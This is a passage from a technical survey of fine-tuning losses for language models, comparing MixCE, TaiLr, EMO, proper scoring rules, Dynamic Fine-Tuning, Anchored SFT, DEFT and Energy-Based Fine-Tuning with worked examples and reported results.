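In MixCE the weight can't fall below η, whereas in TaiLr it can fall almost to zero. Early in training, the model gives nearly every token a low probability, so Ji and colleagues set a minimum weight in TaiLr to let it learn at all. Both formulas depend only on the model's probability, so a typing error and an equally improbable but correct word get the same weight. The next section covers newer fine-tuning methods that use similar weights on much stronger models.

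### EMO

Cross-entropy treats a synonym of the correct token as an error like any other. *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) addresses this with the earth mover distance, which measures how far probability must move between tokens to turn one distribution into another. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two tokens, and the earth mover distance is the smallest possible total. *EMO* takes the distances between tokens from the output layer of a model pretrained with cross-entropy. That layer holds a vector for each token, and the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Tokens that fit similar contexts have similar vectors, so moving probability between them adds little to the total.

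Finding the cheapest plan takes time that grows with more than the cube of the vocabulary, and standard solvers don't provide gradients. Ren and colleagues therefore use a fixed plan that moves each token's probability to all the others in proportion to the target distribution. The plan may not be the cheapest, so its cost is an upper bound:

EMD ≤ Σ p(i) q(j) C(i, j)

When the target is a single actual token a, all the probability has to move to a, so the bound is exact. It becomes Σ p(i) C(i, a), the average cost of moving the model's probability to a. For example, suppose the actual token is "glad", and the cost of moving probability to it is 0.1 from "happy" and 0.9 from "galaxy". If a model gives "glad", "happy" and "galaxy" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the bound is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the bound is 0.37, while cross-entropy is 0.69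 in both cases.

Ren and colleagues don't train on this cost alone. They give the reason that a weak model would learn slowly, because the costs are bounded. The gradient shows how this happens. The upward push on the actual token's logit equals p(a) times the average cost, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 gets almost no push. The Brier score has the same weakness. EMO's loss is therefore the average of cross-entropy and the transport cost, with the second term scaled up at each step to equal the first. If the scaling factor is worked out for the first prediction alone, the pushes on the logits are:

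| Token | Model's probability | Cross-entropy | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| glad (actual) | 0.5 | 0.50 up | 0.42 up |
| happy | 0.4 | 0.40 down | 0.17 down |
| galaxy | 0.1 | 0.10 down | 0.26 down |

EMO lowers the nonsense's probability more than the synonym's, although the synonym still loses some. Because of the scaling, the combined loss always has the same value as cross-entropy, so a developer who wants to track the transport cost during training must log it separately.

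### Optimum and cost

Reverse divergence and total variation are zero only when the model matches human text, and so is the earth mover distance if the distance between every two different tokens is positive. The losses used in practice lack this property. MixCE and TaiLr use only the probability of the actual token, and by a theorem that Shao and colleagues recall, cross-entropy is the only proper loss of that kind. Both methods therefore sharpen the distribution. In the forum where 70 per cent of answers are curt, suppose a single token decides whether an answer is curt or careful. The optimal model under MixCE then gives curt answers 77 per cent of the time at η = 0.5 and 93 per cent at η = 0.1. Under TaiLr at γ = 0.1 the figure is 74 per cent, but a split of 95 to 5 would become 100 to 0, ignoring the effect of the minimum weight.

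EMO's transport cost isn't proper either. Suppose writers use "glad", "happy" and "galaxy" in shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the transport cost is 0.1 between "glad" and "happy" and 0.9 between either of them and "galaxy". A model with exactly those shares would have an average cost of 0.20, while one that always wrote "glad" would have an average cost of 0.13. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem for targets that spread over several tokens and give a corrected formula. That formula reduces to the original when the target is one actual token, so it helps only if something such as a stronger model supplies the full distribution. The cross-entropy term moves the optimum closer to the true shares, but not all the way.

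MixCE and TaiLr add almost no computation to a training step. They need one probability that the program has already computed, so they also work when cross-entropy is computed in blocks to save memory. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small for five epochs on 50,000 WikiText examples in under an hour with either loss. Tuning η took far more compute because they trained a separate model for each of eight values. The best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the dataset and model size. They consider such a search too compute-intensive for pretraining.

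EMO has no setting to tune, but it has to compute the distance between the actual token and every other token, which takes one multiplication with a frozen copy of the output layer. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 590 million output weights, the multiplication takes about 1.2 billion operations per token, or a tenth of an ordinary training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it takes under 1 per cent of a step. None of the three methods needs rollouts, labels or a second full model.

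### Human comparisons

Of the three methods, only MixCE was evaluated by human readers in these studies. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) with each loss on three collections of text. They showed crowd workers pairs of passages that began with the same prompt. The workers chose the better passage, or neither, based on fluency, coherence, information and sense. Each collection supplied 105 pairs, and three workers judged each pair.

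| Text | MixCE better | Cross-entropy better | Same | MixCE win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 135 | 85 | 95 | 58% |
| WebText (web pages) | 139 | 79 | 97 | 60% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 111 | 119 | 85 | 49% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The passages had similar lengths, so length can't explain the result. The judgements were noisy, though. All three workers agreed on only 20 to 24 per cent of pairs.

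A more serious limit is that both models sampled from their full distributions, which is where MixCE should help most. Developers often use top-p sampling instead, which needs no further training and draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. When Zhang and colleagues tuned p for each model, the MAUVE scores of the two losses differed by at most 0.02 for the small and medium GPT-2 models. A gap remained for the large model on WebText (0.87 against 0.94) and WritingPrompts (0.89 against 0.94). The workers did not compare MixCE with cross-entropy under top-p sampling, which is the comparison a developer would need.

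### Results with MAUVE and other automatic scores

With sampling from the full distribution, MixCE raised GPT-2 large's MAUVE score from 0.75 to 0.95 on WikiText and from 0.87 to 0.94 on WritingPrompts. Some of this gain came from the score's sensitivity to length. On WikiText, human texts averaged 125 words, while the cross-entropy model's texts averaged 115 and the MixCE model's averaged 89. When Zhang and colleagues compared fragments of equal length, both models scored 0.93 on WikiText, while two samples of human text scored 0.97 against each other. On WritingPrompts, the MixCE model still scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the cross-entropy model.

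MAUVE scores also didn't match the workers' preferences. The workers preferred MixCE on WikiText, where the length-controlled scores were equal, and had no preference on WritingPrompts, where MAUVE had risen. Zhang and colleagues note that none of their four automatic measures followed the human results.

Ji and colleagues tested TaiLr with small models. It raised the BLEU score of a German-to-English translation model from 34.27 to 35.05. For BART-base, a pretrained model fine-tuned to write stories, it raised MAUVE from 0.56 to 0.65 with top-p sampling at 0.95. The best γ was about 0.1 for translation and 0.00001 for stories. At 0.00001, TaiLr reduces the weight only of tokens to which the model assigns almost zero probability, so training is mostly ordinary cross-entropy.

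Their story experiment also included a version of GOLD, an earlier method, that weights each token by p(a) alone, which is equivalent to MixCE without its cross-entropy term. In translation it scored 34.68 BLEU, slightly above cross-entropy. In stories its MAUVE score fell to 0.15, and the share of distinct four-word sequences dropped from 84 to 47 per cent. Weighting by p(a) alone may therefore help where one good answer is enough, but it makes open-ended writing repetitive.

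Ren and colleagues compared all three methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 and OPT-125M, another small model, on six collections. Their MAUVE scores for GPT-2 include:

| Loss | WikiText-103 | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
| TaiLr | 0.780 | 0.765 | 0.841 |
| MixCE | 0.776 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| EMO | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.874 |

EMO scored highest on all six collections with both models. The comparison is probably unfair to the other two methods, because Ren and colleagues tried only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for η and γ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on WikiText, the best η was 0.1, and Ji and colleagues found that story quality fell quickly as γ approached 1. EMO's advantage over cross-entropy doesn't depend on these choices.

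In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from GPT-2 large, so they knew the true distribution and could measure error in both directions. Perplexity on held-out text from the larger model rose from 70.1 with cross-entropy to 74.9 with EMO, while the perplexity of the trained model's own output, measured by the larger model, fell from 114 to 56. EMO was therefore 0.07 nats per token worse in the forward direction and 0.72 better in the reverse. No people read these outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain matters to readers.

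EMO's evidence on chat responses comes from LLM judges. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. EMO raised LLaMA-7B's win rate from 59.3 to 68.4 per cent, and Llama 2 13B's from 67.3 to 79.1. The responses had about the same average length, 226 tokens against 233, so the judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the gain. On another instruction set, which gave higher win rates with either loss, Llama 2 7B improved only from 76.2 to 78.8, little more than the sampling error of the difference.

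### Strictly proper alternatives

The Brier and spherical scores also need only ordinary text, and they have the same optimum as cross-entropy. Shao and colleagues compared them with MixCE and TaiLr, which provides an outside check on those two methods. In English–German translation, a model trained with cross-entropy scored 27.61 BLEU. Further training raised this to 27.75 with MixCE, 27.95 with TaiLr, 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. In news summarisation, MixCE, the Brier score and the spherical score each raised ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, by about half a point, while TaiLr lowered it by 0.6.

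Both proper scores belong to larger families with an adjustable exponent. The usual value of 2 worked best, and higher values generally gave noticeably worse results. The scores also interact badly with label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the actual token to all others. Across ten translation directions, fine-tuning a smoothed model with the plain Brier score lowered average BLEU from 33.91 to 33.63. When Shao and colleagues smoothed the score too and added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability was too low, BLEU rose to 34.49. As in EMO, a bounded loss worked better with part of cross-entropy added back.

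LLaMA models fine-tuned with the proper scores did better overall than the cross-entropy model on MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions that developers usually score with an LLM judge. They did especially well at extracting information and reasoning. The cross-entropy model did better at writing and role play, the tasks closest to open-ended text.

The newest models used in these experiments are Llama 2 models from 2023. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* is more recent, but its squared score applies to a different kind of model and provides little evidence about fine-tuning a current chatbot.

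### Whether people judge in the reverse direction

Zhang and colleagues argue that reverse cross-entropy is closer to human evaluation, because raters judge samples from the model by human standards and never see what the model fails to write. The three-continuation example supports this. If raters like both real continuations equally and reject the nonsense, B beats A in 60 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, but cross-entropy ranks A above B.

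The argument assumes that raters score a text by how likely people are to write it. In the forum, a model that gives only curt answers has a reverse cross-entropy of 0.36 and one that gives only careful answers has 1.20, but nine in ten readers prefer the careful answers. Reverse cross-entropy ranks the curt model higher because it favors common text. The studies of probability and quality in the previous section also found that the most probable text is not the best. Reverse cross-entropy matches readers' preferences when they choose between normal text and nonsense, and nonsense was a real problem for GPT-2. But this gives no reason to expect a match when both responses are competent.

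Comparing single responses also hides how little a model's responses vary. GOLD's repetitive stories show how severe this can be, and someone who uses a model every day would notice it. To test the claim, a developer should therefore have people compare sets of responses to the same prompt as well as single responses, with top-p tuned for each model.

If a model still produces incoherent text, tuning top-p should come first because it takes less compute than training with any of these losses. If the text remains incoherent, EMO has larger gains on automatic metrics than MixCE and needs no tuning, but only MixCE has been tested in a human comparison.

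## Giving unlikely tokens less weight in fine-tuning

MixCE and TaiLr both give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but researchers tested them mostly on small models. Since 2025, several groups have used simpler weights of this kind for supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 72 billion parameters. These weights have produced much larger gains on mathematics than the earlier methods did, but they can prevent a model from learning anything from unfamiliar material.

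### A family of losses

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study losses of the form

f(p) = (1 − p^a) / a

where p is the model's probability for the actual next token and a is a setting that the developer chooses. For very small a, p^a is close to 1 + a log p, so the loss approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. At a = 1 the loss is 1 − p, the chance that a token sampled from the model differs from the one in the text.

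The derivative of f with respect to p is −p^(a−1), and the derivative of p with respect to the actual token's logit is p(1 − p). Their product is −p^a(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes that logit up with strength p^a(1 − p), which is the cross-entropy push multiplied by p^a. The downward pushes on all other tokens shrink by the same factor.

| Loss | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 | Push at 0.01 relative to 0.9 |
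|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (a → 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 | 1.0 |
| 1 − p (a = 1) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| a = 10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | almost 0 |

A token with a probability of 0.01 weighs 9.9 times as much as a token with a probability of 0.9 under cross-entropy, but only 0.11 times as much under the loss 1 − p. Li and colleagues also test thresholded cross-entropy, which is ordinary cross-entropy without the tokens whose probability is below a cut-off, usually 0.2.

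None of these losses is proper except in the cross-entropy limit. For a between 0 and 1, the model that minimises the loss raises each token's true share to the power 1/(1 − a) and rescales the results. In the forum where 70 per cent of answers are curt, if one token decides the type of answer, that model gives curt answers 72 per cent of the time at a = 0.1, 84 per cent at a = 0.5, and 100 per cent from a = 1 upward.

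### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived the loss 1 − p in a different way in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the token's probability p and treats that multiplier as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient of −log p is −∇p/p, so multiplying it by p leaves −∇p, which is the gradient of 1 − p. The change takes one line of code. MixCE, an earlier method, also weights each token by p when its cross-entropy share is removed.

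Wu and colleagues derive the method by treating SFT as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response y, receives a reward, and raises the log probability of y in proportion to the reward. Averaged over the model's own responses, the update is

Σ p(y) · reward(y) · ∇log p(y)

SFT on an example response y* uses the update ∇log p(y*). This equals the expected policy-gradient update when the reward is 1/p(y*) for an exact copy of the example and zero for everything else. An example with a probability of one in a thousand would then get a reward of 1,000, and a more likely one would get far less. Wu and colleagues argue that this badly scaled reward makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. DFT's multiplier reduces the reward to 1 for every example.

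The case for DFT rests on its results, because the identity is correct but doesn't establish that cross-entropy is unstable. If the model had to find the example by sampling, it would receive the huge reward very rarely, and the updates would vary wildly. SFT instead presents the example every time, so the factor of 1/p cancels against the rarity, and the gradient on the actual token's logit never exceeds 1 in size. The argument also concerns whole responses, but when the weight was the probability of the full response, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, averaged 15.8 per cent on five benchmarks, about the same as before training (15.9). With token-level weights it averaged 31.6.

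### Results from mathematics to unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues compared cross-entropy with 1 − p on mathematics, medicine and puzzles, starting each time from base models (pretrained models without fine-tuning). They trained on 67,000 worked solutions for mathematics, about 23,000 questions with reasoning for medicine, and 40,000 synthetic puzzles. The puzzles used lettering drawn with keyboard characters, which the researchers assumed to be absent from pretraining data. Before training, they measured the average probability that each base model gave to the tokens of the training responses.

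| Area | Base model | Mean token probability | Score before training | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| | DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.76 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 19.5 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
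| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, the medicine scores are averages over ten, and the puzzle scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. On mathematics, thresholded cross-entropy did about as well as 1 − p, scoring 32.0 with the smaller Qwen model and 38.2 with the larger one. The gain therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, with the exact shape of the weight mattering much less.

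In medicine, Li and colleagues regard the differences as statistical noise, although cross-entropy was slightly ahead with three of the four models. On the puzzles, training with 1 − p made answers worse. On a measure of how closely an answer's spelling matches the correct one, Qwen2.5 7B scored 45 before training, 82 after training with cross-entropy and 10 after training with 1 − p. Small gradients alone can't explain this, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates by their recent size. More likely, the few tokens the model already expected dominated the updates. Li and colleagues likewise say that 1 − p reinforces the model's confident errors on the puzzles.

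They also varied a. On mathematics, accuracy rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1, the lowest value tried, and dropped quickly as a approached 1.

Further tests fit the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model pretrained heavily on code, averaged 77.8 per cent on programming benchmarks with 1 − p and 74.7 with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy scored higher than 1 − p with both models tested in each of seven languages that have little text online, including Yoruba and Nepali. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 16.1 per cent with cross-entropy and 11.5 with 1 − p.

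### How much of the mathematics gain is sharper sampling

A loss could raise mathematics scores a lot without teaching the model any mathematics. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1.0, which draws from the model's full distribution and so favours any loss that sharpens it. In medicine and on the puzzles, Li and colleagues instead used temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token. With full sampling, if one token in 1,000 ruins a solution, 61 per cent of 500-token solutions escape, compared with 95 per cent if the rate is one in 10,000.

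Two other results support this. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on only the 10 per cent of tokens that it already found most probable, and it did better with every loss they tried than with ordinary SFT on all tokens. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from such tokens, but training on them can make it more decisive. Wu and colleagues had the same model answer 100,000 questions four times each and kept about 140,000 responses with correct final answers. Training on these responses gave an average of 24.0 with cross-entropy and 35.4 with DFT. Errors in human-written solutions can't explain the gap, because the model wrote the responses itself, although a correct final answer can follow from faulty steps.

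Sharpening may not explain the whole gain. The medical models also differed in how well they knew the material, so temperature is not the only possible reason for the contrast. A developer can easily test the sharpening explanation by lowering the temperature of the model trained with cross-entropy, or tuning its top-p, and comparing it with the model trained with the new loss. If the gap closes, changing a sampling setting can produce the same gain as the new loss.

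### The test nearest to human preference

Nearly all the evidence for these weights comes from task accuracy, not human preference. Li and colleagues ran the closest test of preference. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 general instructions with responses, once with 1 − p and once with cross-entropy. They then compared the two models of each size on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions, with an LLM rather than people choosing between the responses. The figures below are the win rates of the 1 − p models against the cross-entropy models. The length-controlled figures correct for the LLM's preference for longer answers.

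| Model size | Win rate of 1 − p | Length-controlled win rate | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 42.0% | 41.0% | 0.00005 |
| 7 billion | 49.0% | 49.6% | 0.000002 |
| 14 billion | 57.1% | 57.5% | 0.000001 |

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the sampling error of each figure is about 1.8 points, and the results for the smallest and largest models clearly differ from an even split. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from 1 − p because they start with more knowledge. They say that only model size changed, but the learning rate also fell by a factor of 50 from the smallest model to the largest, and the batch size fell from 8 to 2. The weights of the 3-billion-parameter model may have moved much further from their starting values, and that alone could change which loss does better. Li and colleagues don't report mean token probabilities for this experiment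 either, so it doesn't test whether that measure predicts preference.

AlpacaEval compares single responses, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of variety. The same weight caused such a loss in Ji and colleagues' story experiment, although the model there was far weaker than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Noise or the thing to be learned

A low probability can mean that the training text is wrong, that it uses one of several acceptable wordings, or that the model hasn't yet learned what the text is meant to teach. The formula p^a(1 − p) can't distinguish between these cases.

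Cross-entropy pushes a model harder toward each training token than 1 − p does, which reduces errors faster when the token is right but does more damage when it is wrong. Li and colleagues compare the two objectives at the very start of training. They prove that if the model already gives high probability to most training tokens, 1 − p reduces errors faster, but only if a large enough share of the training tokens is wrong. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, cross-entropy is faster unless almost every token is wrong. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as a single correct token in every context. It still shows that the choice depends on the data as well as the model, so a strong model is not enough to justify a lower weight if the data are clean.

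Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with multiple-choice science questions. With correct labels, Qwen2.5 14B scored 95.0 per cent after training with cross-entropy and 93.4 with 1 − p. After they corrupted some labels, the scores were 27.0 and 91.6. Cross-entropy's drop to 27.0 is hard to explain by label noise alone. They describe the corruption as small, and if a small share of labels is wrong at random, a model that minimises cross-entropy still gives the right answer the highest probability. The score is close to guessing among four options, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

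Wu and colleagues found a clear case where the model needed to learn from the unlikely tokens. They trained it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions typed into a search engine. Accuracy rose from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent with cross-entropy but fell to 30.1 with DFT. On mathematics, by contrast, the tokens that remained least probable after DFT were mostly commas and words such as "the" and "let", where another choice would often have worked as well. DFT's advantage over cross-entropy also shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0 when Wu and colleagues switched to better data, consisting of solutions written by a strong reasoning model and filtered for correctness, although they also trained for three epochs instead of one.

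For human preference, the third case may be the most common, because SFT is often meant to replace something the model usually does with something it rarely does. Suppose a model opens 95 per cent of its answers with a compliment to the user, and a developer fine-tunes it on responses that go straight to the point. If the model gives the first word of such a response a probability of 0.02, cross-entropy pushes that word's logit up with a gradient of 0.98. The 1 − p loss pushes it up with a gradient of 0.0196, one-fiftieth as much, and thresholded cross-entropy would skip the word entirely.

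### Drift and the anchored version

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object that DFT reinforces its own weighting. A token that becomes more probable gains weight, which makes it more probable still, while other tokens lose influence. Training then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, and the model drifts from its starting point. In their medical experiments, the KL divergence between the original model and the DFT model grew large.

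Their repair, Anchored SFT (ASFT), adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ · KL(reference model ‖ trained model)

The reference model is the frozen starting model, and λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty changes each token's logit in proportion to the reference model's probability for that token minus the trained model's. This stops the trained model from giving very low probability to words that were plausible under the reference model, but it does not restore the missing gradient on unlikely training tokens.

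| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 medical questions | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 medical questions | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| 10,000 coding examples | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

Zhu and colleagues also report DFT's first result as 26.0 in another comparison, but both figures are below the score before training. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, ASFT scored about four points higher than DFT with 100,000 examples and about the same with 30,000.

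The coding result is useful because 1 − p had helped Qwen2.5-Coder in Li and colleagues' experiment. Llama 2 is an older, general model and much weaker at programming. So which loss works depends on the model as well as the subject.

Drift explains why DFT needs an anchor, but it doesn't fully explain why ASFT does so well. Cross-entropy with a KL penalty also has an anchor and gives unlikely tokens their full weight, yet it scored only 31.0 on the first medical task, 11 points below ASFT. ASFT looks promising, but its score fell when the medical data grew tenfold.

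ASFT also needs more memory and training time than DFT, which matched ordinary SFT on both. Full ASFT raised memory from 39 to 88 GB and training time by 24 per cent, somewhat less than the one-third increase that operation counts would suggest for a reference model of equal size. Storing the reference outputs in advance is less practical for ASFT than for methods that need one probability per token, because its penalty uses the whole vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, a million training positions would fill 64 GB at two bytes per number.

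A variant that uses LoRA doesn't need the second copy. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so switching the matrices off recovers the reference model. This variant needed 41 GB of memory and scored 39.5 on the medical task.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an anchor that needs even less compute, adding α times the ordinary cross-entropy to the DFT loss. Each token's weight is then p + α, which is MixCE's formula up to a constant factor. On mathematics, this was competitive when α was between 0.05 and 0.5, but accuracy fell from 27.5 to 16.8 per cent as α rose from 0.01 to 10. On the medical task, accuracy was between 34 and 37 per cent, better than DFT alone but well below the KL version.

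### Weights that depend on the model's uncertainty

Another approach uses the rest of the model's distribution to guess why a token is improbable. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps in the model's knowledge from conflicts with its confident predictions. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.01 in two places. In the first, the remaining probability is spread thinly over hundreds of words, so the model is uncertain and could learn from the token. In the second, one other word has a probability of 0.98, so the token conflicts with a confident prediction. Every loss in the f(p) family treats the two places alike.

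Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, it is high at the first position and low at the second. An earlier method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, uses entropy to reduce the weight of tokens that contradict a confident prediction. Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), instead uses a form of entropy to set the exponent a separately at each position. The exponent is near 0 when the model is uncertain, so the loss behaves like cross-entropy, and it moves toward 1 when the model is confident. The push on the actual token would therefore be close to 0.99 at the first position and could drop toward 0.01 at the second.

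They also propose a version in which a depends only on the actual token's own probability:

a = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If the program treats a as a constant when it computes gradients, the weight p^a never falls below about 0.88, so this version stays close to cross-entropy for every token. Suppressing conflicts strongly requires information about the other tokens, which DEFT uses.

Wang and colleagues report that DEFT outperformed cross-entropy in nearly all areas with seven base models, including areas where the models started out weak. That would remove the main drawback of 1 − p. But if a model confidently predicts a false fact or a style that readers dislike, an entropy-based weight will preserve the behavior the developer wants to change.

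### Measuring token probability before choosing a weight

Li and colleagues suggest measuring the base model's probabilities on the task before choosing a loss. A developer can do this with a few hundred training examples, formatted as they will be in training. One forward pass gives the probability of each actual token and takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text. The developer should average these probabilities directly, over the response tokens only. Converting cross-entropy back into a probability gives a different number, because cross-entropy is an average of logarithms. For "The food was delicious.", the mean probability is 0.19, but the conversion gives 0.12.

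In Li and colleagues' experiments, 1 − p or a threshold brought large gains when the mean token probability was near 0.8, made no clear difference when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and failed when it was below 0.1. They tested nothing between 0.6 and 0.76. These ranges come from one set of experiments on three kinds of task, so they give a reason to try a weight but not a rule for choosing one. Li and colleagues also warn that probability can be a poor guide to ability when a model is confidently wrong.

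The mean probability can also be high when the tokens that matter are unlikely. Suppose that in a 100-token response, 95 ordinary words have a probability of 0.84 each and five new names have 0.01 each. The mean is 0.80, the same as in the mathematics data. The names receive 25 per cent of the total upward push under cross-entropy, but only 0.4 per cent when the loss is 1 − p, and none with a threshold of 0.2.

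The developer should therefore also read about 100 of the tokens with a probability below 0.2. If most are errors or arbitrary wording, thresholded cross-entropy is the simplest alternative to try, since it did as well as 1 − p on mathematics and needs no second model. If many are facts, names or the first words of a style that the examples are meant to teach, cross-entropy is the safer choice. If the tokens are a mixture of both, DEFT or ASFT may be worth comparing with cross-entropy in a small trial. The developer should tune the sampling settings separately for each model and have people or an LLM judge compare the responses.

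## Judging whole continuations instead of single tokens

The losses covered so far score one token at a time, with each token following text that a person wrote, whereas a model answering a user continues its own text. Two recent methods address this difference by training on whole continuations, without human ratings. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) samples short continuations from the model and rewards those that resemble the human text. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) trains the model to favour the human text over automatically generated alternatives.

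### The mismatch between training and use

Cross-entropy training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from a prefix of human text. Even if it predicts one token badly, the next prediction still starts from the human text. When the model writes its own answer, a wrong token stays in the answer and the model has to continue from it. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, 87 per cent of its 200-token answers will contain at least one error, and human text has few examples of how to continue after one.

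A model that had learned the true distribution of the next token in every context would not have this problem, but real models only approximate it. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Braverman and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about each next token as it generated text. The uncertainty should have stayed level if the output was like human text, but it grew steadily.

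Jelassi and colleagues' own evidence for the mismatch is weaker. They measured the gap between a model's continuations and human ones and found that it grew with length, which they call a genuine calibration failure. But their measure includes the variation among human continuations, and they prove that this part cannot shrink as the continuations get longer. Even a perfect model could therefore show a growing gap. Comparing models at the same length is still valid, because the human variation is the same for all.

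### How Energy-Based Fine-Tuning works

Researchers at Harvard and Microsoft developed EBFT and described its training steps in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026). Each training text is first cut at regular intervals. The text before each cut becomes a prompt, and the tokens after it are the human continuation. In the coding experiments, the cuts were 8 tokens apart, and the model sampled four 8-token continuations of each prompt. A text of 1,024 tokens gives 127 prompts. A modified attention pattern lets the model continue all of them at once, so generation takes 8 sequential steps instead of about a thousand.

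A frozen copy of the starting model then reads each prefix together with each continuation. The program joins the copy's activations from several layers into a vector of several thousand numbers, called the features. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of human continuations. A training text has only one human continuation per prefix, so the program uses that continuation's features in place of the human average. This adds a constant to the loss but doesn't change the gradient.

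To lower this loss, the program gives each rollout a reward:

reward(j) = 2 φ(j)·φ(human) − the average of 2 φ(j)·φ(k) over the other rollouts k

Here φ is a feature vector and the dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first term, the alignment term, rewards similarity to the human continuation, and the second, the diversity term, penalises similarity to the other rollouts. Suppose the human text has features (1, 0) and two rollouts have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first rollout gets 2 − 0 = 2 and the second gets 0 − 0 = 0. If both rollouts have features (1, 0), each gets 2 − 2 = 0.

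The last step is a policy-gradient update, which uses each rollout's reward minus a baseline computed from the other rollouts. Developers can also add a cross-entropy loss on the human text, with a small weight γ.

### What the reward favours

The diversity term keeps EBFT from always favouring the most common text. Suppose that, in the forum where 70 per cent of answers are curt, curt answers have features (1, 0) and careful ones (0, 1). If a model gives each kind half the time, curt answers get an average reward of 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 and careful ones get −0.4, so training makes curt answers more common. Both rewards reach zero when 70 per cent of the model's answers are curt. EBFT therefore trains the model towards the same frequencies as cross-entropy does, even though nine readers in ten prefer careful answers.

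Jelassi and colleagues describe the loss as strictly proper if the features are rich enough. A few thousand features can't be, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows a billion two-token continuations, so many distributions besides the true one also minimise the loss. Adding cross-entropy with any positive weight makes the true distribution the only minimiser.

The reward can also give partial credit for different wording, much as EMO does for single tokens by using distances between token embeddings. Suppose one rollout matches the human features (1, 0) exactly and another says the same thing in other words, with features (0.8, 0.6). Their rewards are 0.4 and 0. This gap is much smaller than the 2-point gap between the matching and unrelated rollouts above.

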